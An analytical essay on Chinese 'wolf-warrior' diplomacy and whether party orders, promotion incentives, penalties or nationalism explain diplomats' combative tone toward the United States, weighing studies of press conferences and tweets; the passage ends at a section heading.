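# Wolf-warrior diplomacy and the career incentives of Chinese officials toward the United States

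## Who China's diplomats are and what "wolf warrior" means

Wolf-warrior diplomacy is combative public language by Chinese diplomats against foreign critics, many of them American. It drew wide attention from 2019 onward. The usual explanation is that the Chinese system promotes officials who make a show of toughness and punishes those who look weak. If that is right, Chinese officials also have a career reason to concede little in negotiations, including the talks on AI that China and the United States agreed in 2026 to hold.

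The best-known case for the career explanation is a Twitter quarrel in July 2019 between Zhao Lijian, then the second-ranking diplomat at China's embassy in Pakistan, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Ambassadors from 22 countries had just signed a letter urging China to stop arbitrary detentions of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the Xinjiang region. Zhao defended Beijing and wrote that white people in Washington never go to the south-west of the city because black and Latin people live there. He corrected this to the south-east and added remarks on American racism since the colonial era. Rice called him "a racist disgrace" and asked the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Cui Tiankai, to send him home. Zhao replied that Rice was a disgrace too, and that he lived in Islamabad, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former US national security adviser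 Susan Rice calls Chinese diplomat Zhao Lijian*. A spokesman for the foreign ministry in Beijing said he was not aware of the situation.

Zhao left Pakistan soon afterwards and became deputy director-general of the ministry's information department, according to BuzzFeed News' *Beijing's Chief Troll*. Ben Smith, who wrote the article and was then BuzzFeed's editor, had assumed that Beijing had recalled Zhao for the outburst. *In China, a young diplomat rises as aggressive foreign policy takes root* (Zhai and Tian, Reuters, 2020) cited two people familiar with the matter who said young colleagues had gathered at Zhao's office to cheer his return. The China Project's *Diplomats and state media screech on Twitter as China loses friends* (2019) described the new job as a reward for his diatribes. Bloomberg reported that the promotion signalled approval from above to other cadres (officials whose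 appointments the Communist Party controls).

The lesson may be correct, but one promotion after one quarrel is weak evidence for it. Zhao joined the ministry in 1996 and rose quickly well before he was famous, according to The New York Times' *The Man Behind China's Aggressive New Voice* (2021), which describes his posting to Washington from 2009 as a plum assignment. He might have been due for a senior job in Beijing anyway. His rise also stalled in January 2023, when the ministry moved him sideways to an obscure department, as Michigan Public's *A 'wolf warrior' is sidelined, as China softens its approach* (2023) reported.

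### The label

The name comes from *Wolf Warrior* (2015) and its 2017 sequel, two Chinese action films with Rambo-like heroes. The tagline of one was "anyone who affronts China will pay". According to *China's Wolfpack*, by the Bloomberg reporter Peter Martin (2021), foreign journalists began applying the title to diplomats after a series of incidents in 2018 and 2019. China's ambassador to Sweden, for instance, told Swedish radio that his country had fine wine for its friends and shotguns for its enemies. The Swedish foreign ministry summoned him more than 40 times in two years. The pandemic then established the label, especially after Zhao suggested in March 2020 that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan.

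In China the term can be a compliment. When Zhao became a ministry spokesman in February 2020, People's Daily Online highlighted a reader's comment that "our wolf warrior" had never lost a battle (China Media Project, *Growling Back at the West*, 2021). The state-owned *Global Times* wrote of fans aged 15 to 25 who liked the "Wolf Warrior" style (Loh, 2020). But Chinese diplomats mostly dislike the term. Le Yucheng, then the ministry's top vice-minister, called it a "discourse trap" meant to stop China from fighting back.

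Some writers, such as Jiang in *The Rise and Fall of the Wolf Warriors*, apply the term to diplomats' actions as well as their rhetoric. That definition would include the 2018 incident in which four Chinese diplomats pushed uninvited into the office of Papua New Guinea's foreign minister to demand changes to a summit communiqué. Limiting the term to public language is more useful for testing the career explanation, because researchers can measure language over time. *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy* (Lim, Ito and Zhang, 2025) tracked the tone of the ministry's press conferences and found that it became markedly more negative from July 2019, the month of the quarrel with Rice, and softened slightly after September 2022.

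Most Chinese diplomats do not talk like Zhao. Martin said in an interview with China Leadership Monitor (2022) that the majority still behave professionally and do not make headlines. In the same month that Zhao blamed the US Army for the virus, Ambassador Cui said it would be "crazy" to spread such theories. Both men worked for the same ministry under the same leader, so any account of what the system rewards has to cover Cui as well as Zhao.

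### A career in the foreign ministry

The foreign ministry is large for a central government ministry in Beijing, with an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 staff. In 2019 it ran 276 embassies and consulates, more than the United States did. Its diplomats alternate between postings abroad and jobs at headquarters. In an embassy they rise from third secretary to second secretary, first secretary and then counsellor. In Beijing they move up through division director and deputy director-general to director-general, who heads a department. The next ranks are ambassador and assistant minister, followed by vice-minister and foreign minister.

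The most important promotion is to vice-minister rank, which separates the top of the ministry from ordinary ambassadors and department heads. *The Politics of Promotion in China's Foreign Policy Bureaucracy*, which covers 1,357 senior diplomats, lists in its appendix the countries to which China has historically sent ambassadors of this rank: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Japan and North Korea. China's ambassador in Washington is therefore a grade above its ambassadors in most other capitals. Only about 180 of the 1,357 diplomats reached vice-minister rank. At the height of his fame, Zhao was at least two steps below it.

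The party controls diplomats' promotions. In 2019 it appointed Qi Yu, a deputy head of its Organisation Department, which handles personnel, as party secretary of the foreign ministry. Qi had no diplomatic experience, and the choice surprised many insiders, Shi and Mai reported. The party secretary is in charge of the ministry's personnel, so diplomats' prospects depend partly on someone whose expertise is in assessing officials. The criteria are mostly hidden, but Chinese diplomats told Loh, for *China's Rising Foreign Ministry*, that their activity on Twitter now counts in performance appraisals. Appraisals that count activity do not necessarily reward insults, though Loh adds that envoys often try to outdo one another online.

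The foreign ministry ranks below the party's Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the commission's office. *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs*, by the political scientist Guoguang Wu (2021), traces how that office grew. In the 1980s its forerunner was a small advisory staff that never outranked the ministry. By 2018 its director, Yang Jiechi, sat on the Politburo, the party's top body of about 25 people, and outranked the foreign minister, Wang Yi. The ministry's list of its own duties, in its *Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) 2022 Budget* (2022), begins with implementing the foreign-policy directives of the party's Central Committee.

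Scholars disagree about how much influence this leaves diplomats. Several describe the foreign ministry as low in rank and nearly powerless. Loh thinks they underrate it. He points out that its budget doubled between 2011 and 2018 and that its officials increasingly speak for the military and the commerce ministry as well as themselves. But he does not claim that diplomats can overrule or resist the leadership, so the disagreement is smaller than it first looks. Martin calls diplomats "consequential messengers", which seems about right.

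### The other officials who deal with Washington

Officials outside the diplomatic service handle much of China's business with the United States. The commerce ministry deals with trade, and the ministries of state security and public security, the armed forces and several party departments have their own foreign dealings. Economic officials also have their own foreign counterparts. In June 2008 Wang Qishan, a senior official who was not a diplomat, told the US treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, that China was no longer sure it should be learning from the American system. The foreign ministry's formal role on trade, science and technology is to coordinate with the relevant departments and make suggestions to the leadership, but it organises arms control negotiations itself.

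These officials do not all face the same pressures as diplomats. The foreign ministry is the only official institution that gives daily press conferences, so its officials speak publicly far more than commerce or science officials do. It is also under pressure to overcome a reputation for softness. Nationalists used to call it the "Ministry of Treason" for its supposed compromises on sovereignty, and members of the public mailed it calcium pills to suggest that its diplomats needed more backbone. The Ministry of State Security has no such reputation. Findings about diplomats therefore may not apply to generals or science ministry engineers.

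The distinction is not sharp, however. A Chinese trade diplomat told Martin (2019), in *Diplomatic Outbursts Mar Xi's Plan to Raise China on the World Stage*, that being a dove in China had never been easy, but that now all except the most senior officials avoided voicing moderate views of the United States in public. This is a single anonymous remark, but it suggests that caution about looking soft had spread beyond official spokespeople by early 2019, before most foreigners had heard of Zhao.

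### Zhou Enlai's "civilian army"

Martin traces the fear of looking weak to long before Xi, to 1949, when Zhou Enlai, the first foreign minister of the People's Republic, had to build a diplomatic corps from almost nothing. The new government had rejected the Nationalists' diplomats, so Zhou recruited graduates, former soldiers and peasant revolutionaries, most of whom spoke no foreign language. Diplomacy also had a shameful reputation, because the last imperial dynasty's envoys had signed agreements that gave foreign powers trading privileges and control of territory, including Hong Kong.

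Zhou told his recruits to think and act like the People's Liberation Army in civilian clothing. This meant working in pairs and never meeting foreigners alone, so that each diplomat could report on the other. They asked permission before acting, even on trivial matters, kept to approved talking points, and reported afterwards what they had said and heard. They could not date or marry foreigners. Zhou drilled into them that "diplomatic authority is limited", meaning that the ministry carries out decisions made by the party.

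Much of this survives. American officials who dealt with the Chinese embassy in Washington around 2010 told The New York Times that its diplomats nearly always came to meetings in pairs. One official said that nobody at the embassy wanted to be the person who went out and met Americans alone.

Martin argues, drawing on dozens of interviews and more than 100 memoirs by former ministry officials, that this discipline makes the corps unusually responsive to the political mood in Beijing. In the mid-1950s and again in the 1990s, the leadership wanted friends abroad, and the diplomats worked to win them with some skill. During the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political terror that Mao began in 1966, they shouted slogans at foreigners and handed out copies of his Little Red Book. If Martin is right, harshness is not a fixed trait of the corps, and it could take a soft line if the leadership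 wanted one.

### Four claims in one

The career explanation bundles together at least four claims:

- Orders: the leadership tells diplomats to be tougher, and they obey. Two people with direct knowledge told Zhai and Tian that Xi had sent diplomats a handwritten message in 2019 calling for more "fighting spirit", the party's phrase for readiness to struggle against opponents.
- Rewards: tough diplomats get better jobs. Ryan Hass, who worked on China in Obama's National Security Council, told Martin that Beijing rewards aggressive advocates of its views and scorns the timid.
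- Penalties: officials who look weak, or too close to foreigners, lose standing or their posts. Martin thinks fear drives diplomats as well as ambition, and cites Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which has punished more than 1.5 million officials and treats political disloyalty as a kind of corruption.
- Public opinion: a nationalist audience at home applauds harsh words and resents soft ones, and officials play to it, or to superiors who are watching it.

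People tend to conflate these four explanations, which may all be true at once but predict different things. If diplomats were only following orders, the tone of the whole corps should change when the leadership changes its mind, and a loud diplomat should gain nothing over a quiet one who also obeyed. If rewards matter, loud diplomats should rise faster than colleagues of similar age and rank. Fear of penalties alone should produce dull diplomats at least as often as fierce ones, because a frightened official can stay safe by reading out the talking points. Public opinion should affect spokesmen more than trade negotiators, because spokesmen are more visible to the public.

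Some diplomats may also simply mean what they say. Years before he became famous, Zhao had a private lunch in Washington with Daniel Markey, a former State Department official, and showed real anger at how the United States was treating Pakistan. Some of Zhao's colleagues reportedly found him unusually nationalistic. Another diplomat asked Zhai and Tian why Americans could criticise China constantly while the Chinese could not scold them back. For people like this, the incentives may do little more than free them to say what they already think.

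All four claims are also about what officials say in public. What they concede in private needs a separate explanation, and they can be combative in public while compromising in private. In 2001 a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft. Yang Jiechi, then ambassador in Washington, went on CNN, compared the United States to a reckless driver who had killed a member of someone's family, and demanded an apology. The two governments settled on a text in which the Americans said they were "sorry" without formally apologising, and Chinese diplomats have since praised the compromise as "diplomatic wisdom". The episode did not visibly harm Yang's career, and he became foreign minister in 2007 and joined the Politburo ten years later.

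Liu Huaqiu's case is, if anything, stronger evidence that toughness is not the only way for Chinese diplomats to advance. As a vice-minister, he served as a secret go-between with the White House after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Wu credits his 1994 promotion to head of the government's foreign affairs office to his success in that work, which the Chinese public could not see.

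## How the party leadership sets diplomats' tone

The claim about orders is the easiest of the four to document, because Xi has given many of the orders in public. In his speeches, he tells cadres of every kind to show fighting spirit, but he does not tell diplomats to insult anyone. The foreign ministry has to work out what fighting spirit means at a press conference or on Twitter.

### Xi's speeches on struggle

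Xi tightened the party's control over diplomats before he publicly asked officials to fight. In June 2018, as the trade dispute with Washington worsened, he told a foreign affairs meeting that all external work should follow the party's central leadership, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping puts out a call to diplomats*. Analysts thought he wanted to override the separate interests of the many agencies that deal with foreigners. Yang Jiechi likewise wrote that diplomatic authority lies with the party's Central Committee, in an essay that CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in translation. Zhou Enlai had taught his recruits much the same principle, which is about authority rather than tone.

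Xi gave his best-known speech on struggle on 3 September 2019, when he opened a training course for young and middle-aged officials at the Central Party School in Beijing. *Xi calls for fighting spirit in face of risks* (Xu, 2019) reported that he urged them to embrace a fighting spirit so that they could fight and win. He used the word *douzheng*, which translators render as "struggle" or "fight", nearly 60 times, according to *Xi Jinping and China's new era* (Wang, Meng and Xu, 2019). The next day the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, ran a front-page commentary that Bloomberg described as toughly worded and that chided some young cadres as "weak-kneed and unwilling to fight".

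This was unusual language for a modern Chinese leader. An analysis of the People's Daily in Hong Kong Free Press (2019) found that no other top leader since the reform era began in 1978 had consistently used the related phrase "great struggle". But Xi was speaking to officials in general, most of whom never meet a foreigner through their work, and the struggles he had in mind included economic and political risks at home.

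The phrase reached the foreign ministry as a whole two months later, in November 2019. At an event in Beijing for the ministry's 70th anniversary, Wang Yi, the foreign minister, urged more than 1,000 current and former officials to show more fighting spirit in the face of international challenges. This account comes from a Reuters report summarised by CCAS, an Indian think tank that follows China. One of Reuters' sources said it was the first time diplomats had heard this demand. Reuters added that Wang gave no explicit direction, so his listeners did not know how much fight he wanted or against whom.

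China's diplomats can echo Xi's tone within a day. In March 2023 he said that an American-led campaign of "containment and suppression" had brought China severe challenges, and he called on the public to "dare to fight". The next day Qin Gang, then foreign minister, warned Washington of possible "conflict and confrontation" if it did not change course, Fortune (2023) reported. Qin seems to have taken his cue from Xi. John Delury, a China specialist at Yonsei University in Seoul, thought Qin was expressing a widely held view that the United States was coming after China. Both may be true, and the timing alone does not show which mattered more.

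Xi asks diplomats to be both tough and friendly. In December 2023 he told China's envoys to become a "diplomatic iron army", loyal to the party and "daring to fight", Fox News reported, quoting the state news agency Xinhua. In the same speech he told them to make broad and deep friendships and win people's hearts, according to Reuters' *Xi urges Chinese envoys to create diplomatic iron army*. Dai and Luqiu (2022), in *Wolf Warriors and Diplomacy in the New Era*, argue that Xi's diplomacy has always contained these two conflicting parts, an egalitarian "shared future for mankind" and a harder "dare to fight". A diplomat who wants to obey Xi therefore has to decide which part applies to the person he is dealing with.

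### Qi Yu and the inspection of the ministry

Speeches alone may not change much in a large ministry, but the party also had more direct ways to influence diplomats, and it used several in 2019. Qi Yu, a personnel official with no diplomatic experience, became the ministry's party secretary on 29 January. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had also given the job to an outsider, Dai Bingguo, but Dai came from the party's international department and knew foreign affairs. Lim and colleagues read Qi's appointment as a message that the party expected loyalty and alignment from its diplomats.

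Qi began with study sessions. In March he held an enlarged meeting of the ministry's party committee, which stressed that diplomats must follow the party centre strictly in thought and action. In June he launched an education campaign across the ministry and asked diplomats to meet the challenges of dealing with major powers with "new spirit and new conduct". On 11 September a team from the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection arrived. Such teams check whether provinces and central ministries are carrying out central policy. This one stayed until 25 November and reported in January 2020.

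The inspectors gave the ministry what Lim and colleagues call a "failing grade", finding that it had not properly absorbed or carried out Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy (Xi's official foreign policy doctrine) or key central directives. Qi responded with new systems and rules. Lim and colleagues think the campaign taught diplomats that passive obedience was no longer enough and that the party wanted an active response.

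The complaint was about doctrine and discipline, not politeness, so the link to harsh language is an inference, though a reasonable one. The ministry had just failed a test of loyalty and needed to show its loyalty, but it had little policy of its own through which to do so. In *What are China's New Wolf Warriors Really Fighting For?* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Ange Vaucher points out that Xi has called on officials to "dare to struggle" while moving decisions up to the party's Foreign Affairs Commission. Diplomats who cannot decide policy can still choose their words, and the spokesmen do so on camera every working day.

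Qi kept up the pressure on diplomats in 2021, when the ministry had them study party history for the party's centenary. He told them to "be brave and good at fighting", according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing asks challenged Wolf Warriors to find wisdom in China's past*. The newspaper also reported that even some government insiders questioned the value of the hard line.

### Fighting spirit in the personnel rules

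The party has also written the demand into its personnel rules. Its regulations on selecting and appointing leading officials, *党政领导干部选拔任用工作条例* (2019), took effect on 3 March 2019 and cover the leaders of central ministries and their department heads, including senior diplomats at headquarters. Article 7 sets six basic conditions, the fourth of which now requires a candidate to have fighting spirit and the ability to fight. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *《党政领导干部选拔任用工作条例》规定的6项基本条件* gives an older wording, in which the fourth condition requires dedication, a sense of political responsibility, practical experience, organisational ability and professional knowledge, but does not mention fighting.

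Three years later the party added a penalty. Its rules on moving officials down as well as up, *推进领导干部能上能下规定* (2022), list 15 grounds for deciding that someone is unfit for a post. The third is a weak sense of responsibility and fighting spirit, such as retreating at a critical moment for the interests of the party and the state, or handling a major risk badly. Officials judged unfit can be moved sideways, removed or demoted. According to Xinhua's *China issues regulation on managing, overseeing leading officials* (2022), the aim was to bring forward outstanding officials and filter out mediocre ones.

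These texts are the clearest evidence that willingness to struggle is a formal criterion in Chinese officials' careers, but they are weaker evidence that the system rewards rudeness to Americans. Fighting spirit takes up half a clause in a long list that also covers loyalty, honesty, competence and the ability to work with people one disagrees with. The 2022 rules include threats to people's lives and property, so a county official who runs away from a flood shows weak fighting spirit just as an ambassador who keeps quiet about Taiwan does. Under the same list, officials can also be penalized for failing to ask for instructions and report back on major matters, so a diplomat who improvises an insult could, in principle, be penalized too.

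### Over-compliance

In *Overreach* (2023), Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former State Department official, argues that vague demands backed by real penalties can have a stronger effect in Xi's China than he intended. Officials who are unsure what Xi wants, and who see that he values loyalty above all, do more than he asked for, which Shirk calls over-compliance. They also keep quiet about the costs, so he may not learn that they have gone too far.

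Diplomats do not have to be fanatics to adopt a harsh tone. Suppose a diplomat does not know how harsh a statement his superiors want, and each step too soft would harm him nine times as much as each step too harsh. His best choice is then the level that he thinks has a 90 per cent chance of being harsh enough, which is well above his best guess of what they want. The numbers are invented, but he would lean towards harshness whenever being too soft would harm him more than being too harsh. Once his colleagues have made the same calculation, he treats their statements as new evidence of what is normal, and his own can become harsher again without any further order.

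In 2019, Wang Yi asked for more fighting spirit without explaining what he meant. The leadership also sent the opposite signal that year. Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post that internal briefings had asked government officials and state media not to be overly or unnecessarily critical of the United States, in the hope of winning over sympathetic Americans during the trade war. Diplomats such as Zhao heard, or could have heard, both messages, and they chose toughness. It is hard to explain that choice by obedience alone, unless they thought the call for toughness was the one that counted.

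If diplomats over-comply because they fear being punished for softness, nearly all of them should do it, since nearly everyone in the ministry faces the same penalties. If most stayed mild, either softness was less dangerous than this explanation requires or they had found an easier way to look loyal. Testing the explanation therefore requires knowing how many diplomats became harsh, and when.

### When the tone changed

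Lim and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to establish when the tone changed. They collected 34,607 exchanges between reporters and spokespeople at 6,892 foreign ministry press conferences from January 1997 to December 2023. They scored each exchange with a general Chinese dictionary that gives words positive or negative weights, and averaged the scores by month. They then used change-point analysis to find dates when the average and variability of the monthly scores shifted abruptly. They did not specify any dates in advance, so their preferred explanation could not influence which dates the analysis found.

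They separated exchanges that mentioned members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, from the rest. The tone toward other countries hardly changed, with a score of about 0.1. The tone toward OECD members fell in July 2019, fell again in early 2020 and recovered slightly in September 2022, but had not returned to its earlier level by the end of 2023. On a second measure, based on a small set of hostile and friendly words, the first drop came in June 2019 and the recovery in August 2022. The table lists these dates beside the party's interventions.

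| Date | What the party did | Tone toward OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Xi chaired the first session of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | |
| January 2019 | Qi Yu became the ministry's party secretary | |
| March 2019 | New selection rules required fighting spirit | |
| June 2019 | Qi launched an education campaign in the ministry | |
| July 2019 | | Sharp turn for the worse |
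| September 2019 | Xi gave his speech on struggle; the inspection began | |
| November 2019 | Wang Yi asked diplomats for more fighting spirit; the inspection ended | |
| January 2020 | The inspectors reported failings | |
| Early 2020 | | Further drop |
| May 2021 | The Politburo studied China's image abroad | |
| September 2022 | New rules made weak fighting spirit a ground for removal | Slight recovery |
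| January 2023 | The ministry moved Zhao Lijian to another department | |

Lim and colleagues conclude that party intervention was probably the main cause of the harsher tone, ahead of nationalism or geopolitical tension, though they do not claim to have proved it. Their strongest evidence, in an appendix, is that individual spokespeople differed only slightly, and the negative answers in the harsh period did not come from any one person. Zhao was the most famous, but his colleagues scored much as he did. If each spokesperson had been acting separately to win promotion, one would expect a wider gap between the ambitious and the cautious.

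The dates are weaker evidence than they seem that the leadership set the new tone. The tone changed before Xi's speech on struggle, before the inspectors arrived and before Wang Yi's appeal, which a source described as the first of its kind. Only Qi's appointment, the new selection rules and his early campaigns came early enough to have contributed. The handwritten message from Xi that Zhai and Tian reported may have too, but they date it only to 2019. According to Lim and colleagues, Dai and Luqiu studied 20 years of the same press conferences and saw hostile answers rise sharply from 2018. If that is right, the change began before Qi was appointed.

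In the summer of 2019, mass protests were also under way in Hong Kong, the United States had restricted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and 22 ambassadors had signed the letter on Xinjiang. Lim and colleagues scored each question and answer together, so a month of hostile questions about Hong Kong would probably lower the score even if the spokesperson's habits had not changed. Dai and Luqiu did find that the hostility under Xi was confined to specific issues. The second drop has the same problem, because it came just after the inspectors' report but also just as Covid-19 spread from Wuhan and foreign governments began to blame China.

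The ministry's tone toward rich democracies had also turned strongly negative around 1999 and 2000, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, though the data for those years are thin and the size of the drop is uncertain. The party had not yet sent in Qi Yu or demanded fighting spirit, so a foreign crisis can harden the ministry's language without that pressure. But the new harsh phase lasted longer than the crises that might have started it, and party pressure seems to me the better explanation for its length. Events could have set off the change in July 2019, and fear of the inspectors could then have kept diplomats from softening their tone.

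The vocabulary was also new. Lim and colleagues used a regression that keeps only the words that best predict a harsh exchange between January 2020 and September 2022. In their fullest model, the strongest predictor was a word for responsibility for a crime, with a coefficient of 0.172, and words for "politicians", "manipulate" and "smear" also ranked high. "National sovereignty" had a coefficient of only 0.012, and "territory" and "core interests" were more typical of other periods. The wolf warriors were mostly accusing and rebutting people, above all Americans, rather than stating new demands. This fits a display of loyalty better than a bargaining position, though an official who is simply angry at an accusation would probably use the same words.

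### How common the harsh messages were

At press conferences, the ministry speaks with one voice. Individual diplomats had more freedom on Twitter, where only a small minority were harsh. An analysis in The Diplomat, an online magazine about Asia, covered more than 13,000 tweets by Chinese ambassadors between June 2019 and July 2020, when wolf-warrior diplomacy became famous. Only 5 per cent contained angry, wolf-warrior rhetoric. The few ambassadors who used it often were still mild most of the time, and were mainly in countries on bad terms with the United States, such as Venezuela and Iran.

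Ambassadors also rarely wrote the angry tweets themselves. Many retweeted Zhao or Hua Chunying, another prominent spokesperson. A careful official would do this under the pressures described above, because a retweet puts his loyalty on record without making him the author of a message that Beijing may later decide went too far.

For *Strategic Profiles and Tactical Shifts*, Sullivan, Struve and Wang (2025) collected 964,591 tweets from 187 official diplomatic accounts between January 2017 and July 2022. They hand-coded a sample of 3,846 for topic, place discussed, purpose and assertiveness, then used a clustering method to sort the tweets into five recurring types. One type provides information, mostly about the economy and technology, and another promotes Chinese culture and tourism. Two rebut criticism, one over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and human rights and the other over Taiwan. The fifth,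 which they call the Provoker, attacks the United States and the West and comes closest to what people mean by a wolf warrior.

The two mild types dominated throughout. The three assertive types surged briefly at moments of friction, and they rose together in the middle and later part of 2019, close to the date that Lim and colleagues found by a different method. Sullivan and colleagues see the simultaneous rise as a sign of a deliberate decision, since diplomats acting on their own would have been less coordinated. That is plausible, but a shared shock such as the Hong Kong protests could also have provoked many diplomats at once.

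These counts somewhat understate what foreigners heard. Sullivan and colleagues sampled by week and by user to keep the busiest accounts from dominating. That is the right way to describe the diplomatic corps as a whole, but it gives less weight to constant posters like Zhao. Counting tweets also treats an ambassador's photograph of a lake in Xinjiang as equal to an accusation against the US Army that spread worldwide. Still, the low numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that every Chinese diplomat must perform toughness to survive, since most seem to have kept their careers while tweeting about vaccines, trade and scenery.

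### The 2021 study session and the softening

On 31 May 2021 the Politburo held a study session on China's communication with the world. Xinhua published a summary the next day, and foreign newspapers focused on Xi's call for a "trustworthy, lovable and respectable" image. Because the leader had apparently asked for a softer tone on a known date, this should have been a good test of whether diplomats simply obey.

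Brazys, Dukalskis and Müller (2022), in *Leader of the Pack?*, ran that test on more than 200,000 English-language tweets posted by nearly 200 diplomatic and state media accounts between January and October 2021. They labelled 1,000 tweets by hand as friendly, neutral or wolf-warrior and picked out words typical of the friendly and wolf-warrior tweets. A program then scored the remaining tweets by how close their vocabulary came to those words. To compare accounts in OECD countries, which sent 10,066 of the tweets, with all the others, they took the change in the OECD accounts' scores after 1 June and subtracted the change in the other accounts' scores over the same weeks.

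The OECD accounts became friendlier by a very small amount, 0.1 to 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the difference became consistent only after about six weeks. Brazys and colleagues illustrate its size with two tweets. In one, the ambassador to Barbados asked for collaboration on the origins of Covid-19, "not blame". In the other, which was slightly friendlier, the ambassador to Suriname noted that more countries were approving Chinese vaccines.

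Even this small effect is uncertain. Everyone in the data had seen the announcement, so there was no untreated group, and Brazys and colleagues admit that some unobserved event could have moved the OECD accounts. Lim and colleagues tried a similar comparison on the press conferences at five different party interventions and found an effect at all five. This suggests that the method picks up a general drift between rich and poor countries, which makes the effect hard to attribute to one meeting. Sullivan and colleagues found that challenging and provocative tweets increased in the second half of 2021, during arguments about a possible laboratory leak and around the party's centenary. Both results could be right, because accounts in rich countries could have softened relative to the others while total hostility rose.

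Diplomats may have changed so little because Xi had not clearly asked them to. The summary of the session also mentioned a "public opinion struggle", and the expert who addressed the session, Zhang Weiwei of Fudan University, was known for urging China to be more confident and to publicise the West's faults. Three months later, according to *Party officials called on to firm up beliefs* (Xu, 2021), Xi told another class of young officials never to yield an inch on matters of principle.

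The clearer softening at the press conferences came in September 2022, and it is hard to explain by orders alone. None of the five interventions that Lim and colleagues list falls in that month. Zhao's transfer came four months later, so it could not have caused the change, although both may have followed from the same decision. The public language of struggle was also getting stronger. The party published its rules against weak fighting spirit that same month. *Chinese diplomats will continue 'struggle' to protect national sovereignty, says foreign vice-minister*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister, told the party congress in October that diplomats would keep up the "spirit of struggle". Xi's "iron army" speech came a year later. Either the leadership gave instructions about tone that outsiders cannot see, or diplomats had learned that they could show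 fighting spirit without sounding like Zhao.

### Harsh to Tokyo, warmer to Washington

Jost (2024), in *Have China's Wolf Warriors Gone Extinct?*, warned that Beijing might return to combative diplomacy, and within a year it did. Chinese diplomats had spent months trying to set up a high-level channel to the new Trump administration. After President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, the leadership ordered what Reuters' *How China went from courting Trump to 'never yield' tariff defiance* described as a "wartime" posture. Officials in the foreign and commerce ministries had to cancel holidays and keep their phones on around the clock. Party propaganda officials took a leading role in framing the response, and government spokespeople posted clips of Mao saying that China would never yield. This is the best-documented case of officials changing their tone on orders from the leadership,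 and it involved the commerce ministry as well as diplomats and spokespeople.

The next famous outburst was aimed at Japan. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about Japan's right to intervene militarily in a conflict over Taiwan. Xue Jian, China's consul-general in Osaka, responded with a post about having to "cut off a dirty neck without a moment's hesitation". The foreign ministry kept up the quarrel. Its spokesperson asked where Japan intended to take relations with China, and Beijing imposed export controls on Japan.

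Vaucher argues in the RUSI commentary that the post had more to do with pressure inside China than with Japan. Purges had shaken the armed forces, the foreign ministry was short of candidates for its top job after Qin Gang's fall, and harsh words let officials signal loyalty at a time when they could be promoted or removed. This is another case of over-compliance, with more at stake. Vaucher presents this as an interpretation, without evidence of what Xue or his superiors were thinking. Domestic pressure may explain why someone wanted to sound fierce, but it cannot explain why he did it to Japan, since diplomats in Washington worked under the same purges and the same rules.

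By then, the language toward the United States was becoming friendlier. *Außenminister Wang Yi* (Arends, 2026), a profile in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, says the foreign minister, once known as the architect of wolf-warrior diplomacy, has grown gentler and now presents China as a peacemaker. In 2016, three years before the term "wolf warrior" was applied to diplomats, Wang told a journalist in Canada that her question was full of prejudice and arrogance. In April 2026, according to Pakistani accounts, he personally telephoned Tehran and pressed Iran's leaders to accept an American ceasefire proposal.

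The foreign ministry has long been harsher toward some countries than others. In Lim and colleagues' data, the tone toward Japan became strongly negative in the mid-2010s, during the dispute over the Senkaku islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. Between 2020 and 2022, exchanges about the United States had the lowest average score of any region, 0.047, compared with 0.089 for Africa. An article in China Leadership Monitor offers an explanation that does not involve diplomats' careers. It describes Xi as an ideologue in how he diagnoses the world, but one who bases his decisions on calculations of hard power. On that view, the ministry is rude to whichever government Xi thinks he can safely confront or needs to deter, and polite to those he wants something from.

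I find this selectivity much easier to explain if the party rewards diplomats for following its line, whatever that is, than if it simply rewards toughness. A system that rewarded toughness would make diplomats harsh toward everybody, and most of all toward Washington, the opponent that matters most in Beijing. If so, a diplomat who softens on instruction is looking after his career just as much as one who shouts, because the people who set the line also control appointments.

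Ambition can be distinguished from obedience only when a diplomat goes further than the party line requires. The spokespeople in Beijing rarely seem to do so, since their scores are so similar. Zhao Lijian did so on Twitter as a middle-ranking diplomat in Islamabad, and Xue Jian may have done so in Osaka, although Beijing clearly disapproved of his target. Most ambassadors could have done the same but did not. Whether that was wise depends on what happened to the careers of those who did.

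## Whether tough diplomats are promoted

Xiaolin Duan, a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, argued in The Diplomat in 2023 that wolf-warrior language attracts media attention, which some opportunistic diplomats can use as a "short cut" past their colleagues to a promotion. *Understanding China's Recent Wolf-Warrior Propaganda* (Duan 2022) describes how this might work. A diplomat who attacks foreign critics becomes known to superiors who share his nationalism and wins fans among the public. Either could help him when a better job opens up.

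Duan compared this argument about diplomats with a popular explanation of China's economic boom, in which provincial leaders competed for promotion by making their provinces grow faster. The party can rank provinces by growth, but the argument has a gap because outsiders do not know what measure, if any, the foreign ministry uses to rank its diplomats. Duan called for research to find out.

Loh made a similar claim in June 2020, naming new incentives for assertiveness as one of three causes of the change in tone, alongside Xi's ambitions and a generational shift in the ministry. Martin was more cautious in Axios' *New book explores origins of China's wolf warrior diplomacy* (2021), saying that as politics at home grows tenser, diplomats behave in ways they feel will advance their careers and help them manage uncertainty. His claim is about what diplomats believe, so it could be true even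 if no one has ever gotten a job by using harsh language.

Duan (2023) stresses in *Domestic sources of China's wolf-warrior diplomacy* that most Chinese diplomats remain conservative and orthodox in their work, so career motives could explain the conduct of only a few. Jost, who is more sceptical, thinks that foreign criticism of China and Xi's direct orders explain the harsh language better than officials' efforts to please their superiors. His view carries some weight because he co-wrote the most systematic study of which Chinese diplomats are promoted.

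### Who reaches vice-minister rank

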